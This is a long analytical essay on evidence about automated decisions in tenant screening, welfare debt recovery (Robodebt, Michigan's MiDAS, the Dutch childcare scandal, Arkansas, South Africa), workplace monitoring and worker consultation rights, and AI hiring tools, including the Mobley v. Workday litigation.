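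The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* tells landlords that HUD's enforcement now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination and that the department has revoked some of its guidance. In February 2025, HUD's 2024 guidance on tenant screening, which covered AI, disappeared from its public website. In March, HUD officials told GAO that the removal was part of a review to comply with an executive order. The department also told GAO that it was updating the site and that the guidance remained in effect.

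### Why housing has the thinnest evidence

Researchers have randomised extra supervision at a car plant and fingerprint checks at ration shops, but there appears to be no comparable experiment with cameras or screening scores in rented housing. Housing also lacks before-and-after studies like those of Indiana and Arkansas. Researchers could have used HUD's camera grants to compare crime and evictions at housing authorities that won a grant with those at authorities that applied and were turned down. HUD told members of Congress in 2020 that it would evaluate how public housing used facial recognition, but three years later it had done no research on the subject.

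Screening scores are hard to test even with a landlord's full records, because the records don't show whether rejected applicants would have paid their rent. Suppose 100 people apply, the landlord accepts the 60 with the highest scores, and six of them fall behind on rent. If four of the 40 rejected applicants would also have fallen behind, the score was useless, because the rate would have been 10 percent in both groups. If 20 would have, the score saved the landlord a lot of money. Accepting a few low-scoring applicants at random would reveal the difference, but the landlord would bear the cost of any unpaid rent.

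Outsiders have trouble testing the scores too. A researcher can pose as invented renters to test a chatbot that recommends neighbourhoods, but a screening company needs a real person's records and normally reports to a landlord. Rents are easier to study because landlords advertise them. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, whose work GAO cites, found that owners with rent-setting software raised rents and accepted more empty flats when the economy grew, and cut rents in downturns.

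Data on complaints have also become scarcer. HUD and the Justice Department refused to share discrimination data for NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the first such refusal since the annual reports began in 1996. Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. Attempts to cut the groups' federal funding had forced most of them to reduce services and some to close temporarily, so the fall is not evidence that discrimination declined.

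The United States also has no public register of the systems that landlords and housing authorities use. MacMillan had to ask authorities one by one whether they had facial recognition, and about 25 of the more than 85 he contacted did not reply. A register that listed each system, its supplier and the date it came into use would let researchers compare evictions and refusals before and after a landlord adopted the system, though it would not itself measure harm.

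## Court cases and public inquiries into automated benefit decisions

Judges and inquiry commissioners can demand emails, legal advice and test results from governments and question officials under oath, whereas screening companies can usually keep their records private. Statistical audits of fraud scores measure how often a flag is right, but court and inquiry records are better evidence of how a faulty rule came into use, who knew about it and what happened to people who objected.

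### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as they earn more. The tax office knows only what each employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 to late 2019, a government system that became known as Robodebt compared the two. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the software divided a person's annual pay evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the pay they had reported for a fortnight, the government asked them to prove they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded money back.

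Suppose a café worker is on the payroll all year but gets shifts in only half of it. She earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13 she has no shifts, truthfully reports no pay and receives the full benefit. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

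| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with shifts | 13 fortnights without shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | None claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The supposed debt is 13 times $450, or $5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to $6,435, though she owes nothing. The whole error comes from her uneven pay, because the average would have been accurate if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. People tend to claim income support when their pay stops or drops, so averaging was least accurate for the people who most needed the benefit.

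A pilot had shown early signs of this. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, which reported in 2023. Its findings, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, include an estimate from the pilot that, at full scale, 60 percent of the planned interventions would have produced debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

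Before Robodebt, staff examined each file and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new system, recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier. The agency withheld part of the benefits of people who did not arrange repayment within 28 days, and it took tax refunds from people who no longer claimed benefits. It could also bar debtors from leaving the country.

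The government took more than four years to correct the scheme, although its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, after heavy criticism in the press, and concluded that the system was lawful. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

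The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.75 billion. A class action settled for another $112 million, but lawyers reopened it when the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a new settlement (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). It is worth $548.5 million and brings the scheme's cost to the government to more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

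Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim compensation. SBS reports that about 125,000 did. That is only a third of the number who had received refunds, although the people eligible for compensation were not exactly the same group. Like the original debt notices, the settlement required people to read a letter and respond by a deadline.

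### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly earnings. Its MiDAS system, which accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so a person who honestly reported a week without work appeared to be hiding income. Gilman adds that the agency had lost or garbled some data when it replaced its old computer system, and that MiDAS left out recent paper documents.

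When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. It searched six years of past claims, but people who had stopped claiming had no reason to log in, and the agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. MiDAS treated a missing reply as fraud. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal, but most found out too late because the agency often sent letters to the wrong address or sent none. The agency also left more than 90 percent of calls to its helpline unanswered. It had laid off nearly all its fraud investigators when it introduced MiDAS.

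MiDAS made automated fraud accusations for 22 months, until August 2015. The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, which could have been mistaken for a sign that the system worked. A 2016 audit of about 22,000 of the accusations found that 93 percent were wrong. Some of the people it cleared may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, which MiDAS did not distinguish from fraud.

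In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring a person to take part in fraud decisions, and refunded about $21 million. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A $20 million class action settlement followed in 2024, after about a decade of litigation. A separate $55 million settlement, for people who had to repay money before their appeals were decided, was still awaiting approval in April 2025.

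### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays up to 90 percent of childcare costs for families on low incomes. From 2013 its tax authority used a risk model to look for fraud in these payments. Gilman reports that the model associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities, and that one of its inputs was whether a parent had a second nationality.

The repayment rules caused much of the harm. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out what evidence was missing from their files. For years, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court also interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance over a small shortfall. A family that received €10,000 and could not document the last €500 of its own costs might have had to repay all of it. The court abandoned this interpretation in October 2019.

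The authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents, and most of the accusations came from administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. More than 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care, though this figure does not show how many would have gone into care without the debts. Officials misled parliament about the system, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised victims up to €30,000 each, but payment has been slow.

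### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016, two years before its Medicaid work-reporting rule, Arkansas changed how it set disabled people's hours of home care. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system, a program used nurses' assessments to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. It did not check for fraud. The state argued that the system would treat similar people alike, and some people gained hours.

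Colin Lecher described the losses in *The Verge* in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the assessor could not explain why. Clients who objected had to challenge the result without knowing how the program had reached it. Their legal aid lawyers eventually found in court that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that the state had used a version that left out diabetes problems. The cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people.

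A federal judge found Arkansas's notices inadequate, and in 2018 a state judge ordered the state to stop using the method because officials had not properly informed the public before adopting it. An accurate program introduced in the same way could have failed for the same reason, so the state ruling did little to define how accurate such a program must be.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

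South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults left without income by the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with an income of no more than 624 rand. The High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes two automated checks. One searches for the applicant in government databases, such as tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records. The other uses information from the applicant's bank to determine how much money came in that month. If the results conflict, the bank check overrides the database check.

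The bank check counts every deposit as income. If a woman's sister sends her 700 rand to buy medicine for their mother, the woman is over the limit and loses the grant for that month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives loans and money held for someone else as other examples of deposits that are not income. Applicants could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal.

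In January 2025 the High Court found both checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Judge Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to update them. He ruled that only regular income should count and that offices must accept applications in person. He also ordered a plan to pay the 10 to 15 percent of approved applicants who were going unpaid each month.

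Nobody has measured how many people the checks wrongly refuse. The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said in the appeal that up to 33 percent of applicants might be wrongly excluded (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The judgment cites a similar estimate from 2021, which researchers inferred from the age of the government's employment data, not by rechecking refusals. Brickhill also said that applicants file a million appeals a month and lose 99 percent of them. If an appeal only repeats the original check, losing it is weak evidence that the refusal was right.

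The government argues that a system serving millions of people needs quick checks to prevent fraud and waste. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government's lawyers warned that relying on staff would cause "administrative paralysis", and that the changes campaigners want could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. That figure includes a higher grant and income limit, so it is not an estimate of the cost of more accurate checks alone. Brickhill replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online. He also argued that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should openly change who qualifies.

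The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Three months later it had not ruled, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The income limit is still 624 rand, and the monthly bank checks continue. The government has extended the grant, which about 8 million people receive, until March 2028. Its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the court decides.

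### Reversing the burden of proof

Someone who claims to be owed money normally has to prove it, but agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands made the accused person disprove the debt. This matters most when the evidence is old. Suppose 100 people have mismatched records from five years ago, and 20 of them were overpaid. Sixty of the 100 can no longer find their payslips, including 12 of the overpaid. If missing payslips count against people, the agency bills those 60 and the other eight who were overpaid, so 48 of the 68 people it bills owe nothing.

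Agencies can reasonably say that people know their own earnings best. Australian officials defended averaging earnings as the best available evidence, used only when people had not supplied their own. This argument is reasonable for last month's pay but much weaker for pay from years ago, because employers may still have had the records and the agency had legal powers to request them. The case for how Michigan treated people who did not reply was weaker still, because an honest person who no longer checked an account would fail to reply, just as a dishonest one might.

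South Africa's case is different because people who apply for a benefit usually have to show that they qualify. The problem was that applicants had no way to show that a bank deposit had been misread, even on appeal.

Under Robodebt and MiDAS, authorities also pursued former claimants, taking money from their tax refunds and, in Michigan, their wages. Someone who stops claiming benefits may still have to account for years of past records, whereas a warehouse worker who quits is no longer monitored by the scanner.

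### Notices, collection and staff

The notices rarely gave people enough information to contest a decision. Michigan's letters demanded money without stating the facts behind the accusation. Robodebt recipients saw a gross pay figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked. South Africa's government says it gives refused applicants a reason. The Global Center on AI Governance, an adviser to the court in the appeal, argued that a bare online rejection is not enough when a person depends on the money to survive.

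Agencies also collected disputed debts and, in Arkansas, cut care before anyone had reviewed the decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. The state loses little by waiting six months to collect a genuine debt, but a claimant who spends six months repaying a false one may fall behind on rent.

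Staff could have caught many of the errors, but several agencies had removed them from the process or limited what they could do. A whistleblower reported that Australian staff could not check Robodebt's results against evidence people had already supplied. The responsible minister's office said this was incorrect, although the department later added a manual check. Dutch staff reviewed the applications that the risk model selected, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they did not know the reasons for the selection. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard unless reviewers have the relevant information and the authority to overrule the software.

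Individual appeals did not stop the errors from recurring. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. These rulings helped the people who appealed but did not bind the agency in other cases. In Michigan, administrative judges criticised MiDAS for months before the state halted it under pressure from a class action, the press and the federal government. In Hirschman's terms, changing the rule usually took collective rather than individual voice.

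### Simple rules and machine learning

Most of this software did not learn from data.

| Case | What the software did | Years in use | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged annual pay | 2015–2019 | About 381,000 refunded |
| Michigan | Averaged quarterly pay and treated silence as fraud | 2013–2015 | More than 40,000 accused |
| Netherlands | Scored parents' risk of fraud | From 2013 | Up to 30,000 accused |
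| Arkansas | Sorted people into groups with set hours | 2016–2018 | Hundreds by one known error |
| South Africa | Counted bank deposits and searched databases | Since 2020 | Unknown, possibly millions |

Amnesty describes the Dutch risk model as partly self-learning. The other systems used rules that a person could have applied by hand, and automation let agencies apply them to thousands or millions of people with little checking. More sophisticated software would not have fixed the problems with deadlines, notices or the burden of proof.

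Harmful machine learning scores may be less likely to reach court than harmful simple rules, so the fact that only one of the five cases involved machine learning does not show that it is safer. A lawyer can use basic arithmetic to show a judge how averaging produces a false debt. It would be much harder to show that a score built from 300 features was wrong about one claimant.

### What inquiries leave out

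Governments hold inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so these cases show how harm happens but not how often. Suppose 100 agencies automate their checks, and the only five that cause a scandal had all reversed the burden of proof. Those five cases would look like strong evidence against reversing it, even if 60 of the other 95 agencies had done the same without serious harm. In that case, the reversal alone would not predict a scandal. To find out what does, researchers would need to study both the systems that failed and those that worked.

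Many failures may also never become scandals. Robodebt continued after an Ombudsman's investigation, and the Arkansas errors were discovered only because clients had lawyers who could question the state in court. People who lose a small payment may give up without complaining, so a system that wrongly refuses them could run for years without an inquiry.

Politics and legal strategy also affect the record. Australia's Royal Commission was an election promise by the party that defeated the government responsible for Robodebt, but it based its findings on internal documents and sworn testimony. The anti-corruption commission later cleared four of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Settlements, like the one over SafeRent's tenant scores, can leave less evidence behind.

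The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could estimate how common these failures are by inspecting a random sample of systems, including those that had attracted no complaints.

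## Places and firms where monitored people have a right to object

Australians who received a Robodebt notice could dispute it only after the government had calculated the debt. In many European workplaces, staff can object before monitoring starts, because employers must first consult elected staff representatives or get their agreement. Hirschman thought complaints carried more weight when the person complaining might leave. But a legal veto might protect even people who have nowhere else to go, because a manager cannot ignore it as they could a complaint.

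### Staff representatives and digital monitoring

A works council is a body that staff elect to represent them at their workplace. In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, an employer needs the council's approval to introduce technology that monitors employees. Representatives in other European countries have weaker rights, to be informed and consulted.

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such rights prevent monitoring, using a 2019 survey of managers at more than 21,000 European workplaces with at least 10 employees. About a quarter of the workplaces had a trade union, works council or other official form of representation, and 27 percent used data analytics to monitor employee performance. Workplaces with representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor performance this way than similar workplaces without them, and were also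 more likely to have expanded their monitoring in the previous three years.

Firms with representatives may differ from other firms in ways the survey missed. To address this, Belloc and colleagues compared workplaces within four employees of the legal size at which staff in most EU countries gain the right to representation, or stronger rights. If the threshold is 50 employees, for example, a workplace with 52 is probably much like one with 48, except for that right. Workplaces above the threshold were only 4.6 percentage points more likely to have representatives, because staff still have to ask for them. They were also 4.6 points more likely to monitor digitally.

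The second result is too large to take literally, because if representation were the only cause, every workplace that gained representatives by crossing the threshold would have had to start monitoring because of them. Other legal duties can begin at the same size. Chance may also have played a part, since the effect on monitoring was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at workplaces closer to the threshold. The evidence better supports the conclusion that representation does not prevent digital monitoring.

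Belloc and colleagues suggest that representatives make monitoring more acceptable by negotiating limits on how managers use the data, so employers meet less resistance. The link between staff representation and monitoring remained after they allowed for strikes and poor relations at work, so conflict with organised staff does not seem to fully explain it. Another possible explanation is that employers who have to justify dismissals to staff representatives have more use for records.

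The survey question allowed only a yes or no, so a firm that shows staff their own monthly figures counts the same as one that disciplines them over minute-by-minute data. Representatives could therefore have changed how firms monitor without changing how many do. The paper does not measure stress, pay or job satisfaction. Its only outcome is innovation, as reported by managers. In firms where many employees solved unfamiliar problems, monitoring was associated with fewer small improvements to how the firm worked, and representation seemed to offset this. The researchers found this offsetting pattern for only one of six innovation measures, and they call the analysis exploratory.

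### Job satisfaction with and without a works council

*Works Councils as Gatekeepers* (Grund, Sliwka and Titz, 2023) uses surveys from 2014, 2016 and 2018 to track how individual employees' job satisfaction changed when formal performance appraisals started or stopped in German firms with at least 50 staff. In firms with a works council, satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when employees had appraisals. In firms without one, it was about 0.1 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Feedback interviews with a supervisor showed a similar pattern, though part of it disappeared after adjusting for firm size.

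Their explanation is that a works council screens the employer's proposals. German law requires the council's consent to practices or devices that monitor behaviour or performance, and if the two sides disagree, a committee with a neutral chair decides. An employer who expects this has reason to drop a scheme that staff would hate and propose one they can accept. The difference between firms with and without a council appeared only where no collective pay agreement applied, which suggests that unions can have the same effect.

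Employers may gain from this too. Among firms that said they appraised everyone, only 41 percent of employees without a works council had been appraised. The share was about 16 points higher where a council existed. Grund and colleagues think supervisors are more willing to carry out a practice that their staff accept.

An annual appraisal is very different from a scanner that times every parcel. The published version, *Works councils as gatekeepers* (2024), replaces "monitoring practices" in the earlier draft's title with "management practices", which describes the evidence better. Only 1,437 of the 9,857 survey responses came from people in firms without a council, and such firms may also have worse managers. Still, the finding is about a power to refuse, which the text-message complaints line in the Indian garment factories did not give workers.

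### Meta's recording of its American staff

In April 2026 Meta told employees that software called the Model Capability Initiative would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of US staff and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for someone) to use a computer as people do. It promised not to use the data to assess performance. Employees who asked whether they could refuse learned that there was "no opt-out on your work-provided laptop".

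Meta did not give the software to its staff in Europe. Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, attributes this to EU privacy law, which she says does not permit such surveillance. The contrast is unusually clear because one employer introduced one tool and left out the staff with stronger legal rights. But Meta never said publicly that the law was the reason, and it might have started with its American staff anyway.

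The exemption also did not cover emails and chats that colleagues abroad sent to a monitored American. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that a company document confirmed the tool would capture these messages. According to the document, nobody could look up or delete one person's data, because Meta had separated the data from names. European law gives people a right to have such data deleted. A lawyer at the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that using a work chat to train an AI model is incompatible with the purpose for which the employer collected it. Meta told its Irish regulator that European employees' data was not part of the tool's primary purpose. Its spokesman said that the company had reduced the privacy risks and was committed to obeying the law.

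American employees had to rely on protest. They feared that the tool would record passwords, immigration documents and health information, and some complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days. According to heise's *After protests*, some handed out flyers, some repeatedly ignored the consent prompt, and others switched the tool off in their computer's settings.

In early June, Meta made a small concession and let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, after which it restarted automatically. Staff could also apply for a full exemption if, for instance, they handled sensitive material, and Meta said it would summarise what people typed instead of storing the exact words. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that more than 1,500 people had signed a petition by early June.

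Meta went further on 22 June and halted the programme, after one of its engineers discovered that everyone at the company had access to sensitive employee data, reportedly including private conversations and performance information (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The programme was still suspended in September, when the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta says that taking part will be optional if the programme returns, but it has not said whether it trained its models on the data it had already collected.

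Staff protests therefore won half-hour pauses and an application form, and the recording stopped only after a security failure that could have embarrassed the company whether or not staff had complained. Both the protests and the security failure may have contributed to the promise to make the tool optional. The staff were highly paid and had better prospects than JC at her packing station, but in the same weeks Meta announced about 8,000 job cuts, a tenth of its workforce, which made quitting and complaining riskier. Cullen, Li and Li's model predicts that workers recorded for this purpose will hold back what they know, and switching off the recorder is one way to do so.

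### European data protection law in use

European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely, so an employer usually needs another legal ground for monitoring, such as a legitimate business interest that outweighs the harm to workers' privacy. Even if every worker has signed a consent form, the employer must also tell them what it collects, keep only what it needs, and avoid reusing the data for an incompatible purpose.

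Workers can also demand a copy of their data. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an academic's analysis of Irish employees' options, notes that an employer's refusal can serve as evidence in a complaint. There is good evidence that this right helps workers get information, because Uber drivers used it to obtain the records that revealed their fall in pay. It is less certain that the right improves working conditions, since the law did not oblige Uber to restore the drivers' earnings.

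The strongest penalties come from regulators. France fined Amazon over its warehouse scanners, and unions in Ireland, Germany, Austria and Spain made parallel complaints, according to RTÉ. The Conseil d'État later cut the fine by more than half and objected only to how long Amazon kept the data. Packers in French warehouses are therefore better protected against managers reviewing a month of their pauses, but managers can still question them about pauses from the same morning.

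EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where it allows them, the person can usually ask for a human to review the decision. In April 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal applied this law to the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. Later that year another Dutch ruling required Uber to pay about €584,000 in penalties for not complying properly.

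The rulings also matter for benefit agencies and landlords, which likewise say that a person makes the final decision. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, an organisation has to show what that person actually did. But the drivers needed a campaign group, a union and several years of litigation to get an explanation, and most people who lose a job on an app will not have that support.

### New York City's hiring audits

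Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any automated tool that substantially replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they are using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

This is one of the few such laws for which researchers have measured compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences hiring enough to count. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring the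 law. Candidates and researchers cannot tell which from outside.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. The small number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers are obeying the law.

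Atlantic Plaza's tenants were in a much better position because their landlord needed the state's permission before installing face scanners. German employers also have to clear a new monitoring system with the works council before using it, whereas a New York employer can start using a tool and someone else has to discover that the required audit is missing.

### Employers' objections

Employers object to these rights partly because negotiation takes time, which Belloc and colleagues treat in their model as an extra expense of adopting the technology. Their results suggest that this expense seldom stops European firms, but they cover only firms with 10 or more workers, and smaller businesses might find it harder. Another objection is that the rules can cover too much. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted how employers use software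 to discipline and dismiss people, partly because its notice requirements would have applied to firms using harmless tools.

One argument against letting people opt out is security. A company has to log activity on its computers to catch intruders and employees who steal data, and those employees would opt out if they could. This is a good reason to make security logging compulsory, but a much weaker one to make people train an AI model with the same records. An analysis by a Meta employee, which other staff repeated, found that the company had attached its recorder to existing security software and stored the results less securely. Meta's spokesman called the analysis "fundamentally inaccurate". If it was right, the programme weakened the security that monitoring is meant to protect.

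Meta's models may need real examples of how people use menus and buttons, as the company argued, but a firm can ask for volunteers or pay for the work. Scale AI, in which Meta owns a 49 percent stake, pays clinicians up to $120 an hour to write medical questions and grade a model's answers, according to RTÉ. Meta's employees provided their data as part of the job, for no extra pay.

Lawmakers have accepted safety more readily than any other reason to limit the right to object. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, bans software that infers employees' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety purposes. The law also does not count tiredness as an emotion, so an employer may still use a camera that warns when a driver is falling asleep. But an employer can describe almost any monitoring as a safety measure, so someone has to check. A works council can do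 this before the system starts, while a regulator usually gets involved later.

### Rules too new to judge

The ban on emotion-recognition software at work has applied since February 2025, long enough for employers to have changed their behaviour, but there appears to be no count of how many used it before or after. Other rules have only just taken effect or have yet to start.

| Rule | Start | Main protection at work |
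|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Originally August 2026 | Risk checks, human oversight and a right to an explanation |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | A human must decide to suspend or dismiss someone |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Notice, and a right to opt out or appeal to a person |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes software that monitors or evaluates workers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027, as part of a plan to simplify digital law. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that the wider plan could gut workers' digital rights. The Commission said it would clarify the rules.

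The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. It bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while they are not working. The deadline for national laws passed only three days ago, so the directive cannot have produced any results worth measuring. Governments often miss such deadlines. Delays harm workers, but they would let researchers compare dismissals and complaints in countries that acted on time with those in countries that were late.

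The Californian rules apply to larger businesses whose software replaces human decisions, or nearly does, about matters such as hiring, pay and dismissal. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the authority to change the result. An employer that adds a brief human check to every case may escape the rules, depending on what counts as a human decision. The Dutch court had to answer the same question about Uber's reviewers.

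Other proposals have not yet become law. The European Parliament voted by 451 to 45 in December 2025 for new limits on algorithmic management, and the Commission told Carolan in May that a planned law on job quality might take up the subject. The British government promised in 2024 to consult on requiring employers to negotiate with staff representatives before they introduce surveillance technology. This requirement would resemble the German system more than New York's. If the British Parliament applied it only to firms above a certain size, it could be tested in the same way as Belloc and colleagues' thresholds. A survey before it took effect would have to ask workers about stress, pace, job satisfaction and what they would do if they lost the job. The European survey asked managers and included none of these questions.

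## Tests of AI systems that screen job applicants and guide renters

The EU's AI Act and California's new rules cover software that helps choose whom to hire as well as software that monitors existing staff. Job applicants can rarely refuse this software either, because refusing usually means losing the chance at the job. Researchers have begun to test hiring software, mostly on invented applicants.

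### What employers and landlords use

Résumé screeners sort or score applications before a recruiter reads them. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, an American company with one of the best-known hiring platforms. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three Workday features, based on court filings. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants a recruiter might want to contact. Employers choose whether to switch them on.

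Estimates of how many employers use AI for screening vary with the definition. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) repeats an estimate that more than 80 percent of US employers do. It also cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a résumé-writing company, in which about half of employers said their tools reject up to 50 percent of applications before anyone reads them, a range that includes tools rejecting only 1 percent. Workday told a court that 112 of the roughly 600 employers that had turned down a group of its critics had switched on one of the three AI features. These employers are not a random sample, but the figure shows that an employer can use a hiring platform without its AI.

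AI interviewers talk to applicants by voice and pass the conversation to a recruiter. Landlords use chatbots called leasing assistants to answer renters' questions and book viewings. In 2023, Open Communities, a fair housing group near Chicago, sued a property manager, alleging that the manager's assistant turned away people with housing vouchers. The case ended in a settlement. People also ask general chatbots where to live, and the property site Zillow now works inside ChatGPT. There appears to be no reliable count of how many renters use either kind of chatbot.

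### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and employers had rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence by itself, since someone with a 2 percent chance of an offer each time would fail 100 times in a row about 13 percent of the time. The speed of the rejections is better evidence that software made them, although a simple rule, such as a licence requirement, can also reject people at once.

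Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute, and SafeRent made the same argument about its tenant scores. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday continue because employers had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, which would make it their legal agent. She rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, and more than 15,000 have joined the age claim.

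In 2026 Lin also held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. On 22 June she held that the plaintiffs could also use California's stricter civil rights law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law the company would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were. In the same order Lin allowed a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software treats medical leave and patterns of recovery as signs of illness. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

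In her latest reported ruling, on 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal against the decision on age before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No ruling has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action on behalf of all affected applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. It argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from employers whether or not they used the AI features. But people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their accounts would describe rejections by both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection more likely. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

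### Changing only the name

Economists test employers for racial bias by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In one such experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, employers contacted people with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than people with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with similar pairs. Each model considered 24,024 pairs for real entry-level vacancies and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

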